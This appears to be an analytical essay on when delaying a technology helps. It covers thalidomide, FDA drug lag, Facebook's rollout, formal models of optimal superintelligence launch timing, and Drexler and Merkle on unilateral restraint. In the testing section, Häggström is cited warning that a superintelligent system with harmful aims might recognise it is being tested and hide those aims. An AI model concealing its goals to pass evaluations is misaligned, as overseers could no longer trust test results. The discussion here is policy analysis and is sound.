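A technology can arrive late because nobody is allowed to use it, or because it spreads slowly after the first people adopt it. A delay before first use gives researchers time to develop theory and run laboratory tests, lawmakers time to write rules, and engineers time to build defences. But they cannot learn during that delay how millions of people will use the technology, or how it will affect them over several years.

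Slow spread does provide that experience, and it exposes fewer people to the technology while others learn from its use. Sandberg gives the example of cars, which spread gradually enough that engineers could see how people were getting hurt and add features such as seat belts and crumple zones. People who crashed before those features existed suffered the injuries that engineers learned from.

How much it helps to slow a technology's spread depends on how quickly the harm appears. Suppose a product makes its users ill after ten years. By the time the first users fall ill, the number of users will have grown 32-fold if it doubles every two years, but only fourfold if it doubles every five. Economists have formally modeled the choice between learning by waiting and learning by doing.

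A ban on use may even make a technology spread faster once the ban ends. If research continues and the necessary inputs accumulate in the meantime, a buildup that people in AI policy call an overhang, a technology that would have taken decades to spread may reach everyone within a few years. Society would then have had plenty of time to theorize about the technology but very little to learn from using it.

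### Why the order can matter more than the date

Preparation is easier to assess when it means developing a specific protective technology. If a weapon arrives in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050, people are exposed for ten years. A general slowdown that postponed both by 20 years would leave the same ten-year gap. Postponing the weapon alone by ten years would close the gap, and so would developing the defence ten years sooner. This is the reasoning behind differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002.

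In Sandberg's example of vaccines and long sea voyages, smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, nearly three centuries before a Spanish expedition brought the vaccine there in 1804. Long before the vaccine existed, people used a cruder protection, inoculation, which meant deliberately giving patients a mild infection. Sandberg notes that people in China were doing this by 1549, and perhaps several centuries earlier.

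But the vaccine crossed the Atlantic on a ship, so the protection depended on the same technology that had spread the disease. Many protective technologies depend on the thing they protect against. Nobody could have designed a good seat belt before there were cars to test it in. In such cases, delaying the danger also delays the defence, and the time between them may hardly change.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) includes three kinds of protection: safety technologies, defences and substitutes. Sandberg explains that a safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons, while a defence leaves it unchanged. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy can when it replaces fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled,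 so governments that bought panels early helped make them cheap sooner.

Having the protection is not enough if people resist using it. The American armed forces disliked the locks on nuclear weapons and were slow to install them. Sandberg notes that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

The strategy also requires people to foresee which technologies will be dangerous and to influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In the 1960s, however, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks foresight works better when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature. For example, a powerful quantum computer would break most current encryption,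 so cryptographers have been developing replacements even though no one has built such a computer yet. The US standards agency NIST published the first of these replacements in 2024.

Protecting against a harmful technology also has a political advantage over banning it. A single developer may be enough to defeat a ban, but Sandberg points out that a protective technology may get built with only one willing funder. In an earlier version of their paper, Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues argue that this approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, as low-emission energy does today.

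### Thalidomide in the United States

The best-known case of a country benefiting from waiting is the United States with thalidomide. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative in October 1957, and it was soon available in dozens of countries. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell it.

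The law gave the agency 60 days to object, after which the company could go ahead. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, judged the safety data inadequate. Each time the company sent more, she found the application still incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the company had none.

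In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to an epidemic of missing or shortened limbs among babies born in West Germany. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month, and Richardson-Merrell dropped its application to sell it in the United States in March 1962.

About 10,000 babies affected by thalidomide were born worldwide, roughly half of them in West Germany. The Food and Drug Administration counted 17 in the United States, though some American survivors think the true number is higher. Even these cases occurred partly because the delay in approval did not keep the drug out entirely. Richardson-Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, which the law then allowed without approval, and other women had obtained it abroad. About four times as many babies were born each year in the United States as in West Germany, so a year of sales on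 the German scale could have harmed thousands more.

Kelsey's delay of thalidomide clearly helped Americans, but mostly because Germans were taking the drug while she waited, which revealed its harm. If every country had held it back for the same 14 months and done no further tests, all of them would have approved it knowing no more than before. Kelsey had rightly asked whether it was safe in pregnancy, so a worldwide delay might have led to animal studies. But some common laboratory animals are much less sensitive to thalidomide than humans are, so the studies could have given false reassurance.

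Doctors also identified the danger unusually quickly, about four years after the drug went on sale, because the malformations were conspicuous and otherwise rare. The harm from lead was harder to recognize because it had no such distinctive sign.

Thalidomide finally reached the American market in 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests and used contraception. By then doctors knew that the drug caused birth defects, and the agency had the power to impose those conditions. In Brazil, where doctors had kept using the drug for leprosy under looser controls, babies were born with these defects long after the danger became known in 1961. Both countries knew the risk, so the difference lay in how well they controlled the drug's use.

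### What slower drug approval cost

Congress responded to thalidomide in October 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked and to get the Food and Drug Administration's explicit approval before selling them. Within a decade, critics were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got useful medicines later than other people or not at all. The pharmacologist William Wardell (1973) compared the United States with Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States.

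The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. He estimated that the overall loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Dale Gieringer (1985) estimated that, per decade, American delay led to the loss of 21,000 to 120,000 lives, while keeping out harmful drugs saved 5,000 to 10,000.

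Critics of these studies replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, and that many of the missing medicines offered little advantage over existing ones. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) tried to account for the worldwide decline by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, regulation may have caused part of the American decline, but other factors also contributed.

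The estimates of lives lost are much less certain, partly because they rely heavily on a few important drugs. Wardell thought that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Americans had again avoided a harm that British patients suffered, but they had also missed a real benefit, because related drugs without these effects later proved to prevent deaths after heart attacks.

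In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This supports the view that much of the earlier waiting produced little useful knowledge, since an application can sit unexamined for months when reviewers are short of time.

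Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline were more likely than others to later need serious safety warnings or be withdrawn. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, the deadlines sometimes cut short reviews that were worth finishing.

By the 2000s the lag had reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that nearly two-thirds of the new medicines approved in both the United States and Europe between 2001 and 2010 were approved first in the United States. European patients could now benefit from experience elsewhere more often than American patients could. A country can benefit this way only if another goes first. Under a worldwide ban, there are no early users to provide the kind of evidence that made waiting so valuable in the case of thalidomide.

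### Facebook's spread through American colleges

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004 and opened it to other American colleges in stages, then to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) combines the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. It compares the change in students' answers after Facebook arrived at their college with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

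Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, or about 22% of the average effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The results suggested that Facebook had led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

Selective colleges tended to get Facebook earlier, so the method works only if mental health at early and late colleges would otherwise have followed similar trends. The study also leaves out any benefits students got from the site, such as keeping in touch with friends.

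Students at colleges that got Facebook later avoided the harm for up to two and a half years, but it is less clear that the wait prepared them for it. The study mainly compares students who had Facebook with students who did not have it yet, so it cannot show whether those who got it in 2006 coped better than those who got it in 2004.

The colleges that got Facebook first could have served as a warning to the later ones, as West Germany did for the United States. Because the survey had been running since 2000, much of the necessary evidence existed within a few years of Facebook's launch. But nobody was responsible for checking it before the next group of colleges joined, and the study came out 16 years after Facebook opened to everyone.

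## Mathematical models of how long to wait

American drug regulators spared their country most of the harm from thalidomide, but their later delays kept useful medicines from patients. If a technology gets safer every year while people die because they lack it, there should be a best time to stop waiting. Philosophers and economists have built models to find that time, mostly with advanced AI in mind. The models help clarify what the best time depends on, though they cannot give a date for any real technology.

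### A simple stopping rule

Suppose a new technology would protect people from most causes of death, but launching it might instead kill everyone. People die at a yearly rate m while they wait. The chance that a launch is catastrophic, P, starts at P₀ and shrinks at a rate r as researchers make the technology safer, so that after t years P = P₀ exp(−rt). To keep the calculation short, ignore the value of life before the launch, which is reasonable only if life afterwards is far longer or better. Someone alive today then wants to maximise the chance of living until the launch and surviving it:

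exp(−mt)(1 − P).

Waiting slightly longer has a cost of m(1 − P), because some people die who would probably have benefited. It has a gain of rP, the amount by which the risk of catastrophe falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens at

P = m/(m + r).

This stopping rule gives a level of risk, and the date follows from how long the risk takes to fall that far.

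If the death rate is 2.5% a year and the risk starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate r of 10% a year, people should launch after about 9 years, when the risk reaches 20%. Each person's chance of benefiting is then 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. If r is instead 100% a year, which means the risk falls by 63% in the first year, they should launch after about 3 years, when the risk is 2.4%, and the chance of benefiting is 90%.

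If r is only 1% a year, the rule allows a launch once the risk is 71% or lower. The risk is already below that, so people should launch at once. Waiting 20 years would reduce the risk only to 41%, and 39% of them would die in the meantime.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the wait. Fast progress soon makes the remaining risk so small that reducing it further is not worth the deaths, while with slow progress the deaths outweigh the safety gains from the start. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest possible wait is just over 9 years, when r is about 8%. A starting risk of 90% can justify a wait of up to 24 years.

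### Bostrom's model of superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops a fuller version of this calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe.

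He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could give everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

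(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the calculation also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment, that a failure could do nothing worse than kill people, and that nobody would find another way to extend life.

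People can also launch later, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall over time and counts the years people live before the launch. The best risk at which to launch becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the death rate before a successful launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. Since m₁ is only about 0.07% a year, the answers are close to those of the simple rule. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these best delays, for different starting risks and different rates of safety progress:

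| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 58 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

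Most of these delays are under ten years, and they can leave a high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at the best time still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom then changes several assumptions, and the best delay changes much less when safety improves quickly than when it improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years, and it stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years through all the changes described here. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best under the basic assumptions. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best delay to 29 years, because distant centuries of life then count for little compared with the ordinary years that a failed launch would destroy. If life after a launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. If people also value each extra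 year of life less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years.

The assumed death rate also favours an early launch. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by assuming that everyone has the same constant risk of dying, so an average of 40 remaining years implies a yearly risk of one in 40. But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are far from old age. With a death rate of 0.75%, a starting risk of 50% and r at 10%, the simple rule gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

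Better medicine would lengthen the wait further. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than in 10 years at today's rates.

### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until developers can build a superintelligent system, researchers must study weaker ones and guess which methods will still work on a superintelligent one. Once the system exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

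In his illustration, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. For most starting risks, the best choice is to pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. If the system is five years away, and today's 50% risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

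The length of these pauses mostly reflects the phases that Bostrom assumed. His first three phases end after 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years, and 32 of the 44 pauses in his main set of scenarios end at exactly one of those times. The model gives good reason to pause while safety research is going quickly, but Bostrom guessed how long that would last.

Bostrom also concludes that in many scenarios people should speed up the years before the system exists, if they can, because a month of research on the real system is worth more than a month spent on its predecessors. In the five-year example, the best plan is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

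On this view, an early ban on development puts the delay at the stage when safety research is least productive. But the model treats the loss of safety research in the skipped years as the only downside of acceleration. It leaves out laws and institutions, which may need those years too. It also assumes that developers would still be willing to pause once the system was finished, when the pressure to use it would be greatest. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

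### Testing, and the value of keeping a choice open

People who fix a launch date in advance cannot use what they learn while waiting. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers do not know how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

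A system with a 95% risk passes 5% of tests, while systems with risks of 10% and 20% pass 90% and 80%. A few tests can therefore identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. After each result, the researchers update their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

With testing, researchers can launch early when the results are good and reserve long delays for systems that keep failing. The average wait can be longer or shorter than the best fixed pause. In one scenario, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, but raises the average risk from 15% to 17%.

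Testing is useful because people can postpone a launch but cannot undo one. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is safe and a 50% chance that launching it would kill everyone, and a year of testing would reveal which is true. If it is dangerous, nobody can fix it. The table uses Bostrom's death rate to show the average years of life each choice would give.

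| Life expectancy after success | Launch now | Never launch | Test for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,400 years | 700 | 40 | 703 |

In the first case, testing is clearly the best choice. In the second, it is hardly better than launching blindly, even though it removes a 50% chance of extinction. The possible gain is so large that the 40 years of ordinary life lost in a catastrophe barely affect the total. This is one reason to be careful with Bostrom's estimates of what testing is worth, which never exceed a 4% gain in expected utility. He attributes the small gains to his other modelling assumptions and to tests that are infrequent and not very sensitive.

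Real tests might also mislead people. Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a superintelligent system with harmful aims might recognise its situation and hide those aims. A dangerous system could then pass most of its tests, and each pass would be much weaker evidence of safety than Bostrom assumes. Bostrom acknowledges that even good tests would achieve nothing if the people in charge had already decided to launch.

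### Whose interests count

All these results are averages over people now alive, who would want different launch dates. With r at 10%, someone with a 6% yearly risk of dying, which is typical of people in their early eighties, would want to launch at any launch risk below 38%. A 20-year-old with a 0.1% yearly risk of dying would want to keep waiting at any launch risk above 1%, at least while young. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay.

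He leaves out people not yet born, whose lives may depend on whether humanity survives. If future generations count, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. Individual deaths matter less to the decision, because other people will be born. The same stopping rule applies, with the yearly chance of civilisation being destroyed in this way in place of m.

Suppose the chance is 0.1% a year, and the risk from a launch starts at 50%. With r at 10%, the best time to launch is after 39 years, at a risk of 1%, instead of after 9 years, at a risk of 20%. With r at 1%, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 170 years. Bostrom took this wider view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers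 are consistent, but they answer different moral questions.

Even people who care mostly about themselves might accept a longer wait for the sake of later generations, because a small sacrifice would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. In the example with r at 10%, if people waited 19 years instead of 9, each person's chance of benefiting would fall from 64% to 58%, and the risk of extinction would fall from 20% to 7%.

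Häggström finds the restriction to living people hard to excuse. Bostrom states the restriction openly and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since policymakers might act on it before the other half appears.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing that they would accept 20% either. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren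 would accept a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. That argument does not extend to people who do not yet exist, because they cannot return the concern.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike surgery, which a patient agrees to, a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would have refused. He thinks it would be unreasonable to require everyone on Earth to agree, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority. Neither the 97% threshold nor the delay table includes this requirement.

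The threshold also does not depend on who survives. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. A launch certain to kill 96% of the population would then pass, provided the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy alone is a poor guide to the decision.

### Why gradual adoption can be best

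In Bostrom's model, superintelligence arrives in a single launch. People can adopt many other technologies gradually, and Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) examines how fast they should do so. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back.

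Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely that one will ever come. In the main example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever come has fallen to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain is larger than its expected loss. The expected loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how much harm it would do in that sector, and how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology. Sectors where a disaster would do little harm should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until people are fairly confident that no disaster is coming. If every sector switched immediately, society would lose the option of protecting most of the economy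 from a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible harm from a technology is large, people should often adopt it later if it improves faster. The table applies their formula to their example, in which the old technology improves by 2% a year and a disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times what it produces.

| Years since the start | Share of sectors that should have switched if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Share if it improves by 3.8% a year |
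|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

One reason is that, in the models, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement also makes the possible harm grow faster. The other is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of them. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, these reasons are weaker, and faster improvement does justify faster adoption.

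Without regulation, firms would adopt a new technology too early, because other people would suffer much of the damage. A tax on its use could slow them down. But firms might be keenest to adopt it in the sectors where it would do the public most harm, and a uniform tax would not change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, in that case, regulators could improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Such a moratorium is much narrower than a ban on the technology, and society still gets the benefits in other sectors in the meantime.

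Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives no reason to use a technology in order to learn about it, because they assume that people discover the harm at the same rate however many sectors have adopted it. They defend this assumption by pointing out that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The assumption would have been badly wrong for thalidomide, because people discovered its danger only after so many women had taken it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and suggest that this could justify trying a technology in a few sectors first. Faster learning from early adoption would also make a complete ban less attractive, since a ban would stop the trials too.

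### Speed limits that a later regulator would keep

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. A firm learns by doing when it expands a technology, and learns by waiting as time passes. Learning by doing is risky because, in the model, nobody can scale a technology back after expanding it. Learning by waiting postpones the technology's benefits. The two can also interact, for example when a side effect becomes visible only after people have used a product widely for several years.

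The firm may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and it is more eager to take risks than society is, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or avoids some of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how much its interests differ from the public's, so she looks for a robust rule, meaning one that does as well as possible in the worst case.

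Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" is such a rule. The regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and decides how far to raise the cap next time based on what she has learned. The firm may do as it likes below the cap and pays no tax. The right cap is the scale she would let the technology reach if she controlled it directly and had only her own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator could get by controlling the technology herself, because she could do no better than that if the firm knew nothing she didn't. They then show that the cap always does at least as well. A firm that likes risk more than society does will normally grow up to the cap. If it stays below, it has probably learned something worrying, or wants to be able to stay small in case bad news arrives. Society would want the same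 caution, so the public gains whenever the firm holds back.

Several other rules give the same worst-case guarantee, but a regulator would later want to change them. Some, for example, would impose the same cap and also reward the firm for expanding towards it. Once such a rule was in force, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward, because a firm with private doubts might then stop sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that is also time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no alternative that would be at least as good in every case and better in some.

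A total ban is a cap of zero, and under an adaptive rule it would stay at zero as long as the evidence justified it. If the technology turns out to be safe, a ban that no evidence can change will become unattractive even to the people who passed it, which may help explain why governments repeal bans. A moratorium with a fixed end date may run out while the danger remains. The American ban on supersonic flight restricted speed rather than noise, so regulators now have to repeal it to allow quiet aircraft.

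Time-consistency does not guarantee permanence, however, because the theorem assumes a regulator whose beliefs change but whose goals do not. The countries that left the mine treaty did so because they feared Russia, not because they had learned that mines were safer, so an adaptive rule would not have kept them in. An adaptive rule might even be easier to undo, because a government could loosen it by disputing the evidence, without having to win a vote on repeal.

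Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow growth can also give people time to make a technology safer, for example by developing vaccines or passing laws. In their model, a harmful technology can become beneficial, at a rate that is lower when the technology is already widespread. The adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, but the cap now has to reflect the time protective work takes. They leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

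### What nobody has measured

In each of these models, a single authority can choose and enforce a launch date, an adoption path or a cap. Real developers compete, so one that waits may only let another launch first. The models also depend on numbers their builders had to assume. Acemoglu and Lensman started with a survey in which the median AI expert put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10%, then doubled that figure to allow for lesser disasters. They say the few numbers that determine the best path are hugely uncertain.

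The most important unknown for anyone considering a delay is r, the rate at which waiting makes a launch safer. The next table shows each person's chance of living to a successful launch if people choose the delay without knowing r. It uses the simple model again, with a death rate of 2.5% and a starting risk of 50%.

| Choice | If r is 1% a year | If r is 10% a year | If r is 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
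| Launch at once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wait 3 years | 48% | 58% | 90% |
| Wait 9 years | 43% | 64% | 80% |

In this model, a three-year wait loses at most about 2 percentage points if safety research goes badly and gains 40 if it goes very well. This supports a moderate delay even for people who care only about those now alive and have no idea what r is. The case for a much longer delay depends on knowing more about r or giving weight to future generations.

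But r can vary for the same technology, depending on how many people work on safety, whether they have funding, and whether they can study the systems that worry them. A ban that closed the laboratories could also stop safety research and bring r close to zero. Waiting would then make the eventual launch little safer.

Estimating r would require measuring the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe at two different times, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it even once. Repeated surveys could track experts' estimates of the risk, but if those estimates fell, it would be hard to tell whether the technology had become safer or the experts had got used to it.

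## Whether restraint by some buys time when others continue

A developer that pauses to make a technology safer may only let a less careful rival finish first. The engineer K. Eric Drexler considered this problem in a 1986 book on nanotechnology, which he updated as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006).

### Drexler's four ways of stopping research

Drexler expected engineers to build assemblers, molecular machines that could build products atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He feared that an aggressive state might use them, or advanced AI, to conquer its neighbours, and that dangerous copies might spread by accident. In chapter 12 he considers four ways of stopping the research and rejects all of them.

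Individual scientists could refuse to take part. Drexler thinks this would change little, because other people would carry on the work.

Drexler considers a law against the research in only one city, country or alliance worse than useless. He argues that campaigners can win such a law only where the public has power, so their greatest possible victory would give the lead to a more repressive state. He sees some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because an enemy cannot use them to occupy territory or rule people, and a disarmed country could still resist. An enemy with assemblers or advanced AI might make resistance impossible. A local law does little about a danger that can come from anywhere, though he understands why such laws appeal to people, since stopping a local polluter does reduce local pollution.

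Governments could agree on a worldwide ban, which Drexler finds more promising. A nuclear treaty can define what it forbids, because the weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps. Each step brings medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would struggle to agree where to stop. Inspectors would also struggle to find a microscopic machine or a piece of software.

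One power could suppress the research by force. It would have to conquer and occupy rivals armed with nuclear weapons, hold back its own scientists, and then watch the whole world forever. If it missed something, the threat would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been free to work on defences.

Negotiators can set a limit where no natural one exists. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, defines blindness as eyesight worse than 20/200, which is arbitrary but usable. Verification is a harder problem, but how hard depends on the equipment a technology needs. Today's leading AI companies use large data centres as well as software, and data centres may be easier to monitor.

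Drexler's own field partly tests his claim that others will carry on. In the 2006 preface he reports that molecular manufacturing was taboo in the United States for a decade. The founders of the government's nanotechnology programme excluded it because they didn't want the programme associated with public fears of runaway "nanobots". If restraint in one country lets another take the lead, some other country should have moved ahead, but none had built an assembler by 2006. This is weak evidence against him, because the technology may just have been too difficult.

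### Using a lead to build defences

Immediately after rejecting the four strategies, Drexler calls for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to "postpone threats until we are prepared for them".

Eric Drexler wanted the democracies to develop molecular assemblers first and use the time before anyone caught up to build "active shields", systems of machines that would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He thought the democracies led the world in software and biotechnology, and he wanted them to keep that lead.

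Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* describes how the leader in developing assemblers could gain more time. The leader could distribute assemblers that make only the products programmed into them, which would leave most people with little reason to develop their own. Scientists who needed more freedom could use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, built to destroy their contents if anyone broke in. The leader could also destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler calls these measures "delaying tactics" because he expects someone to succeed independently in the end. Only totalitarian policing could prevent that indefinitely, and he considers such policing about as dangerous as the technology.

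The sealed laboratories would also make the delay useful, because engineers and hobbyists could use them to test prototype shields against dangerous replicators and learn which ones work.

The plan requires rivals to tolerate the leader's advantage while the leader builds the shields. Drexler advises against a secret all-out programme because the Soviet government would learn of it and might attack while it still could. He hopes that open institutions and a promise not to threaten any government's own territory would reassure the Soviets. But in the previous chapter he predicts that a leader unsure of winning an arms race would use its strength to stop others from catching up, which would give the Soviets little reason to feel reassured.

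Drexler is also optimistic about how much the leader could do with the time. He imagines automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than people, so a one-year lead would produce a million years' worth of designs. But physical tests may not speed up nearly as much. If shields take longer to build than the lead lasts, the delay will only have postponed the threat.

### Merkle's objection

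Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher and adviser to the Foresight Institute, rejected Bill Joy's relinquishment proposal within months of its publication. He gave his reasons in a *Ubiquity* interview dated 27 June 2000. The institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment is not effective at all unless it is "absolutely 100 percent effective". If it is 99.99% effective, he argued, the 0.01% who ignore calls for restraint will develop the technology.

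This is a strong argument against relinquishment as a permanent solution, at least when a single group could use the technology to harm everyone. It does not apply to CFCs, where a ban can work well enough even if some producers break it.

The argument is also much weaker if the aim is to gain time. Suppose all the world's developers together would need 10 years to finish a technology, and all but 0.01% of them stop. If speed is proportional to the number of developers, those who continue would need 100,000 years. If speed grows only with the square root of their number, because people duplicate one another's work, they would still need 1,000 years.

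Real holdouts would be faster than this. They could use what others had already published, buy equipment that other fields had made cheaper, and perhaps recruit more people with government money. If the careful developers stopped when the technology was almost finished, the holdouts would have little left to do. The time gained therefore depends on how much work remains and who continues it.

Merkle is right that the people who continue may be more dangerous. After the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union enlarged its programme. When careful developers leave a field for good, the field also loses the safety work they would have done. They can avoid much of this loss by pausing instead, if they keep their staff working on safety and resume before anyone overtakes them.

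### What a twelve-month lead is worth

Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead, meaning that its nearest followers would need 12 months at their usual pace to reach its current position. The leader can pause for up to 12 months before they catch up. If it resumes in time and still finishes first, the technology arrives up to a year later and still comes from the same developer rather than a less responsible one.

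A pause by the leader may also change the followers' pace. If they depend on the leader's published work and slow to 60% of their usual pace without it, work that would have taken them 12 months takes 12/0.6 = 20 months. But they may instead find more money and work harder once they see a chance to win.

| How the followers respond | Their pace | Time until they catch up |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 100% | 12 months |
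| They miss the leader's published work | 60% | 20 months |
| They see a chance to win and work 25% faster | 125% | 9.6 months |
| Both | 75% | 16 months |

The followers would have to increase their effort by two-thirds to make up for the loss of the leader's publications. Most of the delay comes from secrecy, however, which the leader could adopt without pausing. If it also kept its safety research secret, the followers would be no safer when they developed the technology.

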